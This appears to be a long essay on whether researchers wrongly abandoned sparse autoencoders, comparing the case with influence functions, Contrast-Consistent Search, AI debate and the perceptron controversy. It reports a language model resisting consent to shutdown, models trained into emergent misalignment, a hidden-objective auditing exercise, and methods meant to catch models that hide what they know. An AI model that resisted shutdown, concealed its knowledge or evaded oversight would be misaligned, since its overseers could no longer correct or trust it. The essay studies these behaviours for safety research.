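The other main critic is Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommended judging research "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. During his career, neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning had all gone from unfashionable to central. (These are all areas that recovered, so they don't show how often a dismissed area deserves it.)

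In 2026 Potts made a harsher charge about SAEs. He said that from May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, until the DeepMind announcement of March 2025, people talked as if SAEs were the whole of interpretability. Some junior researchers he met could not imagine another approach. He had already objected in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of successes to justify such rapid convergence. In his account, people gave negative evaluations little weight until influential insiders voiced doubts. Attitudes then changed so abruptly that he called the shift irrational, comparing it to hearing that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves and concluding that carpentry is useless.

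Potts co-authored AxBench, on which SAEs steered models badly, and he develops rival interpretability methods, so he is one of the outside critics he describes. He therefore has a reason to say that the field should have listened sooner, but less reason to say that it later became too negative about SAEs. That makes the second claim more credible, although he also worries that the disappointment has spread to interpretability in general, which includes his own work.

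His account of who listened to whom needs some qualification. The DeepMind team cited AxBench among its reasons only two months after the benchmark appeared. Insiders had also discussed the flaws of SAEs before the change. According to its abstract, Nanda's 2024 talk *Sparse Autoencoders* would assess "the biggest problems with them". The change probably looked more sudden to outsiders than to the people making it.

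An insider's doubts also deserve extra weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who prefers rival methods would criticize SAEs with probability 0.8 if they worked badly and 0.5 if they worked well. That criticism multiplies the odds that SAEs work badly by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If a supporter would criticize them with probability 0.4 if they worked badly and 0.05 if they worked well, the supporter's criticism multiplies the odds by 8. A sharp change of opinion after an insider speaks can therefore be rational for someone who has only the two opinions to go on, though someone who can read the experiments has less need to consider who ran them.

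### Was the field over-invested?

If people had crowded into SAEs without good evidence, as Potts says, a large fall in effort was overdue. The DeepMind team also suspected the field had put too much effort into them. Both said this after disappointing results, but Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had published a warning in May 2024, when enthusiasm was at its highest.

Casper had made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, each with a probability. In *EIS XIII*, he scored the paper against them. An achievement to which he had given probability p earned 1 − p points if it happened and −p if it did not, so

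total score = number of achievements − sum of the probabilities

The paper achieved three of the ten items on Casper's list and scored −0.74, which means he had expected about 3.74. The shortfall is small, and Casper wrote and graded the list himself. His more serious criticism was that the paper had no competitive test on a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

Casper had listed six things SAE research might be useful for and did not think it was misguided. One of the more critical commenters thought people systematically overrated this kind of work and wanted less excitement about it. Another commenter replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. These views are compatible, since an experiment can be worth doing at Anthropic without being a good reason for dozens of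 other groups to take up the method.

The warning shows that people could see at the time that competitive tests were lacking. It doesn't establish how many people should have been working on SAEs. But over the following year researchers ran many of the tests Casper had asked for, and SAEs lost most of them, so at least part of the fall was a response to evidence.

### How copying hides evidence

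Economists have a model, called an information cascade, that shows how rational people can copy each other into a mistake. Zollman (2025) explains it in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a marble game. In a small version, a bag contains marbles that are either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. People take turns to draw one marble in private, put it back, and announce which colour they think is more common. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own draw.

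Suppose the bag is mostly red, but the first two people both draw blue and say "blue". The third person draws red. She can work out that the others drew blue, so she has two blues against one red and also says "blue". Everyone after her reasons the same way, so their announcements no longer reveal what they drew.

The first two people both draw the wrong colour with probability 1/9 and the right one with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the group settles on the wrong colour is therefore

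(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

This stays at one in five however many people play, although pooling all the draws of a large group would almost certainly give the right answer. According to Zollman, laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some participants trust their own draw when in theory they should follow the others, which helps later participants.

A cascade requires people to see each other's choices without seeing the evidence behind them. The DeepMind team published its experiments, so a careful reader could judge them directly. A student who hears only that the team has left SAEs is more like the third player. If five groups then leave after reading the same announcement and the student counts them as five independent judgements, the student gives one set of experiments five times the weight it deserves.

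Some people also have far more influence than others. In experiments that Zollman reviews, a group's estimate moved towards the first guesses of its best-connected members. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the SAE boom to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers he mentored. If he is right, the same connections could have spread disappointment as quickly as enthusiasm. This would help explain why opinion turned so abruptly, but confirming it would take data on who changed their mind after hearing from whom.

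### Zollman's model

People can also go wrong when they share all their results, because they may stop producing the results they need. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a computer model in which agents choose between two options, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds with probability 0.501, so it is slightly better, but the agents know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that B is the better option, and the simulation then repeats these steps:

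1. Each agent picks the option that looks better and tries it 1,000 times.
2. Each agent sees its own results and those of the agents it is connected to.
3. Each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

Trials of A teach the agents nothing, because they already know its success rate. If B succeeds k times in n trials, an agent who sees the result updates as follows:

new odds that B is better = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(2k − n)

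Suppose B is the better option but succeeds only 480 times in 1,000 trials. A result this low happens by chance about one time in ten. It lowers the odds that B is better by about 15 percent, so an agent who was 52 percent confident in B is now 48 percent confident and switches to A. If every agent switches, the group gets no more evidence about B and stays with the worse option for good, even though everyone updated correctly on what they saw.

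The connections between agents determine how many of them see the unlucky run. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the run can lead all the agents with weak confidence in B to drop it at once. If the agents form a ring, only two neighbours see the run. Others may keep trying B, and their later results can lead the doubters to try it again. Zollman found that groups with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better option.

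Stubbornness can protect a group in the same way. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman varied the strength of the agents' initial beliefs. When these were weak, the ring did best and the fully connected group worst, but when they were very strong, the order reversed. Stubborn agents in the fully connected group tested both options for long enough and then had the shared data to agree, while those in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. The group needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test both options and then ends.

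The history of research on stomach ulcers resembles the model. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers. Palmer had tested only one way of looking for bacteria, but his study's size and reputation discouraged others from trying another.

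### When the model applies

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. The advantage of fewer connections appeared only when the options were hard to tell apart. With ten agents and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's lead was under two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51 and gone at 0.525. The lead was larger when agents collected less data per round, because small samples mislead more often.

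Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

The risk of dropping SAEs too early therefore depends on the task. Prompting steers models so much better than SAEs do that one unlucky study is unlikely to have misled people about it. A few bad results are most likely to end research too early on discovery tasks, where the comparisons are fewer and closer, and benchmark noise can hide modest differences between SAE designs.

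The model also understates the harm of abandoning a method early. It treats B's success rate as fixed, but methods often improve when people work on them, as SAE steering did.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some people keep investigating the option that looks worse, or that a field require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. They don't recommend hiding results from researchers. Both suggestions have a drawback, since, as Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

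### The perceptron controversy

In a famous example from AI, around the end of the 1960s most researchers turned away from neural networks, the family of methods that includes today's language models. Many people blame *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network. In the version that Minsky and Papert analysed, fixed detectors each take input from a few points of an image. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds them up, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights.

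Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine could do if each detector saw only a small part of the image. One task was parity, which means telling whether the number of black points is odd or even. They proved that at least one detector would have to look at every point. The smallest case has two points, and the output should fire when exactly one of them is black. If each point has its own detector, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t must satisfy

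w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Minsky and Papert also proved that the detectors would have to take input from more and more points as the image grew to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

An extra layer solves the two-point problem. Both weights are 1, the threshold is ½, and a hidden unit contributes −2 only when both points are black. The total is then 1 for one black point and 0 for none or two. Neural network researchers already knew that extra layers could do this, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had no theorem showing that adding layers was futile. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that finding out whether they were right was an important problem.

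Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In the 1980s researchers showed that multilayer networks could learn. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, describes one that learned the two-point task, slowly, in 2,232 training cycles. He writes that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than people thought. He admits to some hostility at the time, partly because he thought misleading applications were wasting money and effort. But he mostly blames a research culture that wanted a verdict on whole mechanisms, when he and Minsky had asked which tasks networks were good for. Neural networks were back in fashion by then, so Papert had a reason to play down the book's hostility. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told an interviewer that the book "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons.

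Historians dispute how much the book mattered, because much of the decline came before it. By 1969 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing. The Stanford Research Institute's group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt continued with little funding until his death in 1971. The big military grants for AI went to symbolic AI, in which researchers write programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

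*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the rise of symbolic AI explains why people read *Perceptrons* as a refutation of all neural networks. That reading helped to legitimize symbolic AI, but the book's results were open to other interpretations. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't judge parity at a glance either, and that supporters had only ever seen the simple perceptron as a first step.

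Olazaran's explanation fits the dates better than the story that one book ended neural network research. But researchers also had technical reasons to leave. They had failed for years to find a good way to train multilayer networks, and one of Rosenblatt's former funders later doubted that Rosenblatt could have used more money well with the hardware of the time. So some decline was probably justified. The mistake was to treat an unsolved training problem as if somebody had proved it unsolvable. A few researchers in the United States, Europe and Japan kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, and the revival drew partly on their work.

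### Signs of overcorrection

One sign of overcorrection is that people repeat a narrow result without its limits, as readers of *Perceptrons* did. The main negative results on SAEs came with such limits, which the summary "SAEs don't work" omits. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* left open whether SAEs help on other tasks, and Nanda wrote in his exchange with Marks that finding "unknown unknowns" with SAEs "remains promising". One could measure the problem by sampling later papers that cite these results and counting how many name the task that SAEs failed at.

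The count would need a comparison, because people also drop the limits of positive results. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of not knowing how AI models reach their conclusions. Casper thought Anthropic's broad claims contributed to such misconceptions, while commenters on his post blamed Andreessen Horowitz. The limits of positive and negative results may get lost for the same reason. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have already heard a claim pass on its correction, so the correction reaches fewer people. A qualification separate from the headline also reaches fewer people.

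Researchers may also extend a verdict to methods that nobody tested. Potts says DeepMind's December 2025 post made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. Some of that scepticism was reasonable, but the team had recommended changing approach within interpretability, which is hard to reconcile with giving up on the field.

Another sign of overshooting would be that opinions follow influential people more closely than results. The dates can't settle whether this happened with SAEs, because AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and the DeepMind announcement all appeared within about two months. Korznikov and colleagues were still referring to "a growing number of negative results" in February 2026, so a further fall in confidence after the announcement may have been justified. A stronger sign would be that people lowered their opinion of SAEs after each failure but ignored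 the improvements in steering.

People may also judge the replacement more leniently than the method they dropped. When Google's linear probes failed on long prompts, researchers redesigned them. This was sensible because the probes had a clear use, but a supporter of SAEs could fairly ask for some of the same patience. Potts draws a similar contrast with post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Researchers in that field did not declare a crisis after reports that some of its breakthroughs came from contaminated test data.

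The most serious sign would be that nobody is left to run the experiments that could reverse the verdict. In Zollman's model, this makes a mistake permanent. It has not happened to SAEs, since researchers published new training methods, selection rules and benchmark audits in 2026.

### What the figures on papers and staff show

Researchers don't seem to have abandoned SAEs. *Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere* (2026), an anonymous set of notes from April, counts at least ten SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at least five at ICLR 2026, two of the largest machine learning conferences. It calls SAEs arguably the dominant method for understanding what neural networks learn.

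The count is informal and has no matching figures for earlier years. It also lags behind researchers' decisions about what to work on. Submissions to NeurIPS 2025 closed in May 2025, less than two months after the DeepMind announcement, so most of those projects must have started before it. The ICLR deadline was in September, so its papers are a somewhat better guide. Many of the papers apply SAEs to new subjects, such as pathology models and computer code, so the number of papers could keep rising even if few people were still trying to fix the method's known defects.

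Staffing figures are also hard to interpret. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the practical approach that DeepMind recommends. This group overlaps with the researchers who use SAEs, because the review's list of outputs for this category includes the auditing exercise in which teams used SAEs to look for a hidden objective. The estimate therefore isn't a count of people who left SAEs. Because it covers a single year, it also can't show whether people are arriving or leaving.

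A better test for overcorrection in effort would use yearly figures that separate people who apply SAEs from people who try to improve them. Overcorrection in belief might be easier to test. Someone could ask researchers for the probability that an SAE will beat a language model baseline on each of a set of new discovery tasks, then run the comparisons. If SAEs won much more often than the researchers predicted, they would have been too pessimistic about that use.

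## Three other methods that met early failures

Nobody knows whether the decision to cut back on SAEs will seem right in ten years. Three other methods reached their low points between 2020 and 2023, so we can already compare the early judgments of them with some later results.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example were missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics to neural networks. If L(z) is the model's error on example z, removing z from n examples changes the model's weights by about

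(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and the Hessian H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying this change by the slope of the error on a test example gives the estimated effect on that test example.

In a toy case, the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single weight θ, and its error on an example z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the mean, 4. Here H = 1 and the slope of the error on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula estimates that removing the 10 changes θ by −6/4, or −1.5. That gives a new weight of 2.5, but retraining on the remaining numbers would give their mean, 2. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, and the gap shrinks as each example becomes a smaller part of the data.

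The derivation assumes that the average error is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Neither is usually true of neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the estimates still matched the results of retraining for a small image classifier, and argued that they could be useful even when the assumptions don't hold.

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested this on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They removed an example, trained further from the existing weights, and compared the change in error with the estimate. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. On a dataset of 150 flowers, a tiny network scored 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, the small network that Koh and Liang had used scored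 0.87, and a much deeper one, ResNet-50, scored 0.22. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the score was below 0.15.

The ImageNet experiment also gave a reason to distrust the test. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes over all the data, the error on one test image changed by 0.68, so extra training could hide any effect of removing one photograph. They suggested removing groups of examples instead.

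Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the flower experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of a network's depth or width. They attributed the failure to the procedure used to check the estimates. But accuracy also fell sharply in their own tests on larger image networks, so they had explained only part of the failure.

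Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a more complete diagnosis. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Two were errors in the calculation, and both were small. The other three came from differences between the question people thought they were asking and the one the formula answers:

- Training from scratch can reach a different solution from training that continues from the existing weights.
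- The usual calculation adds a term that keeps the weights close to where they were.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also changes them for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

Bae and colleagues proposed that influence functions approximate something else, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimize

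average change in predictions − ε L(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the trained weights, ε is the weight of the removed example, and λ sets how strongly the new weights must stay close to the old ones. In words, the model forgets z while changing as little else as possible. The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three possible reference values on handwritten digits.

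| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples per network, the individual figures are rough, but the estimates clearly track the PBRF better than they track retraining.

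The new target could look as if it was chosen to fit the results. It is useful only if it helps with the tasks people had in mind, and Bae and colleagues showed that it can identify mislabelled examples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) asked whether people should abandon the method. It concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of further training, but not the effect of retraining in general.

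Grosse, Bae and colleagues then used EK-FAC, a faster approximation of the Hessian, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). In one test, they looked for the training texts behind an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring texts merely shared phrases with the refusal. In the largest model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. The researchers inferred that larger models generalize more abstractly. They also found that a text's influence dropped to almost nothing if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

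Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF and said they had not addressed how well the PBRF captures what people want to know about training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changing a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

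In 2025 the original aim of predicting the effects of retraining became realistic again. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated influence exactly by tracing each example's effect through every step of training, instead of estimating it from the final weights. They removed random 1 percent subsets of the data and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Bae and colleagues had also retrained from the same starting weights, so the fixed starting point alone cannot explain the improvement. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores.

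Alignment researchers now use influence functions to find the training data that causes bad behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly in general. They trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each selection method. Random removal barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential examples lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing the examples that a classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

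The classifier caught up when half of the training data was good advice, so its weakness was in telling bad examples apart from each other. The Hessian also added little to the estimates, since comparing the gradients ∇L directly, without correcting for curvature, worked almost as well.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that had a certain property, and kept only the test cases that the models solved with those sentences but not without them. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. For one grammatical pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86 percent did. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, at most 35 percent did. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, for example because they mentioned the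 city without the country. For one of the four grammatical patterns, a simple keyword search found the sentences perfectly, while influence functions reached only 30 percent.

The 2020 failure came mostly from poor approximations and, for the largest models, from retraining results that were too noisy to serve as a reference. Basu and colleagues were still right that the estimates available at the time did not predict the results of retraining in deep networks. A team that needed such predictions had good reason to stop, and would have waited five years for MAGIC. But giving up would have been a mistake for people who wanted to find the data behind a behaviour.

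A careful reader could have seen part of this in 2020. Basu and colleagues reported good estimates for small networks, admitted that the reference values for ImageNet were unreliable, and suggested removing groups, as the successful tests later did. But nobody could have known then that the exact calculation would work on a language model.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

If a model knows more than the people training it, they can't label its answers as right or wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a model takes to be true without using labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. It then trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the yes version and p⁻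 for the no version, by minimizing the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for answering ½ to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of ½ give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Before training the probe, CCS subtracts the average activation of the yes statements from each yes statement's activation, and does the same for the no statements, so that the probe can't just detect the word "yes".

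CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten datasets. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the model answer wrongly, which people would want in a tool for catching a dishonest model. The argument for the method was that truth is consistent in a way that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

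In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions a banana, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe doesn't track truth.

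The proof does not show that a linear probe will find such a property in a real model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" to some film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS learned to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive or negative. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn to predict her opinion instead. They concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. On the original datasets, that feature had often been the correct answer, which explains the early success.

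Scott Emmons had already questioned the role of the consistency loss in a May 2023 post. He argued that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the pairs of statements rather than the loss, because simpler ways of finding a direction in the same pairs did nearly as well.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix this by sorting the pairs into clusters, which tend to form around distractions such as an added word, and subtracting the averages within each cluster. The probe is then much less likely to pick up the distraction. But the method cannot distinguish what the model believes from what the model thinks Alice believes, which a safety team needs to do.

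The failure therefore came from the method, because a larger model, more data or a different kind of probe would leave the loss just as easy to satisfy. This general argument justified dropping CCS, and nobody has found a similar one against SAE steering.

The aim of the method survived. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues, who included Burns, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). It doesn't read activations. It looks for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The version for large datasets works as follows:

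1. The model labels every example, and the algorithm replaces contradictory labels with consistent ones that the model finds probable.
2. The algorithm splits the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the others and uses that copy to relabel the group.
3. It resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels, and repeats the process.

ICM did as well as training on correct labels at checking solutions to maths problems, judging whether answers are true, and judging which of two answers is more helpful. It failed when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. That preference was no more natural to the model than any other, so the labels were no better than chance.

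Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies here too, because labels that record a popular misconception can be just as coherent as true ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds theoretical support by showing that methods of this kind succeed when the model's existing expectations approximate well how the data arose. That condition is hardest to check on questions that people can't answer.

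Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much the encouraging results depended on convenient data. They built three kinds of dataset, in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, right and wrong answers were unevenly mixed, or the model had no definite answer to some questions. No technique they tried was reliable on any of the three. Combining several techniques, or adding labels for easy questions, helped only partly.

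People who dropped CCS in 2023 lost little, but those who also dropped its aim would have missed a method that is useful when the wanted concept is already prominent in the model. It is still unclear whether such a method can reliably detect a model that hides what it knows. Most of the case against CCS could have been made from the start. The proof needs only the published loss, and anyone could have run the easy test of adding a random word to some reviews in December 2022.

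### Debate

Debate is another way to get correct answers from systems that know more than the people overseeing them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers while a person judges which one was more truthful and useful. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one number. The first debater states a total. The second disputes it, so the first must state the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of those two sums is wrong too, and the second debater disputes a wrong one next. The list under dispute halves in each round, so after ten rounds the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

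Irving and colleagues generalized this using complexity theory. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify an answer alone if it comes with a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes determining who wins many kinds of games. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when two competing debaters chose the six pixels.

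The first tests of debate with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), largely the same group added a round of counter-arguments. Judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

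A month later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported that people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions much better than the assistant alone or people without it. Someone choosing a project at the end of 2022 therefore had two null results for debate and one success for a trivial alternative.

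The results improved within about a year. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. It reports that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which people did the debating, judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy.

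In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters that could read a passage the judge could not see. A program marked which of their quotations from the passage were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

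Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had co-authored the first null result with Parrish, also worked on this study. They evidently had not taken the earlier result as conclusive evidence against debate.

The two sets of results are closer than the titles suggest. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw none of the passage, so almost any honest quotation would have helped them. Similarly, in Parrish and colleagues' first study, short extracts from the text improved judges' accuracy, although the arguments did not. The debaters, the format and the baseline all changed between the studies, and nobody has shown how much each change mattered.

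*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on the other tasks were mixed. The mixed results matter more for debate's original purpose, because people overseeing a very capable system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

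The theory also needed repair. In the example with 1,024 numbers, the second debater must know which half is wrong, and for a harder question, finding out could take an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out that the original scheme could require an exponential number of steps from the honest debater. They designed protocols in which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent with much more computing power.

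Later work has added detail without settling the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 people in total. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but with a p-value of 1.0, that rise is no evidence of a real effect. With weaker language models as judges, the effects ranged from clear gains to losses.

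Kenton and colleagues' mixed results may be weak evidence about human judges if language models judge debates differently from people. But developers would need AI judges to train systems on large numbers of debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about this use. The judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides how much to reward the answer. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

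Other experiments give reason to doubt that truth has a reliable advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI persuaders gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. When people were unsure of their view, AI persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. These people heard only one side, so the finding partly supports adding an opponent. But if the advantage of truth keeps shrinking as models become more persuasive, debate will favor the honest debater less. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines a related weakness by keeping the facts and conclusion of each speech fixed and varying only their presentation.

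Even a large gain in judges' accuracy would not be enough to make an AI system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what else developers would have to show. The system must have become good at debating, skill at debating must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay that way after release, and the setting must tolerate some errors. Experiments with judges mainly address the second claim.

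The null results of 2022 were failures of one implementation of debate. Giving up on debate then would have been a mistake, since later versions helped people with the same general kind of question, although it hasn't yet been shown to work for its original purpose. There were already good reasons in 2022 to try another version, though they could not show that it would succeed. Judges did benefit from extracts, so they could use the right kind of help. The theory also required arguments to end in something the judge could check, and one or two rounds of free argument did not guarantee that.

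### Why people remember the revivals

People still tell these three stories partly because more happened after the early failures. A method that fails, loses its supporters and never returns leaves little to write about. Prout's hypothesis, the ulcer bacterium and neural networks are famous for the same reason. Anyone who estimates the chance of a recovery from the cases they remember will therefore overestimate it.

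Suppose that a share r of methods recover after an early failure, that people remember a share a of those, and that they remember a share b of the methods that never recover. Among the remembered methods, the share that recovered is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

In a hypothetical case, if 10 percent of methods that fail early later recover, and people remember 80 percent of those but only 5 percent of the others, then 64 percent of the failures they remember ended in recovery.

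It is also easy to misremember what recovered. ICM's later success at unsupervised elicitation can sound like a comeback for CCS, but ICM shares neither CCS's loss nor its use of activations. People who dropped CCS were right. People could also misread the record of influence functions, whose current successes in finding harmful data don't show that the approximations from 2020 could predict retraining.

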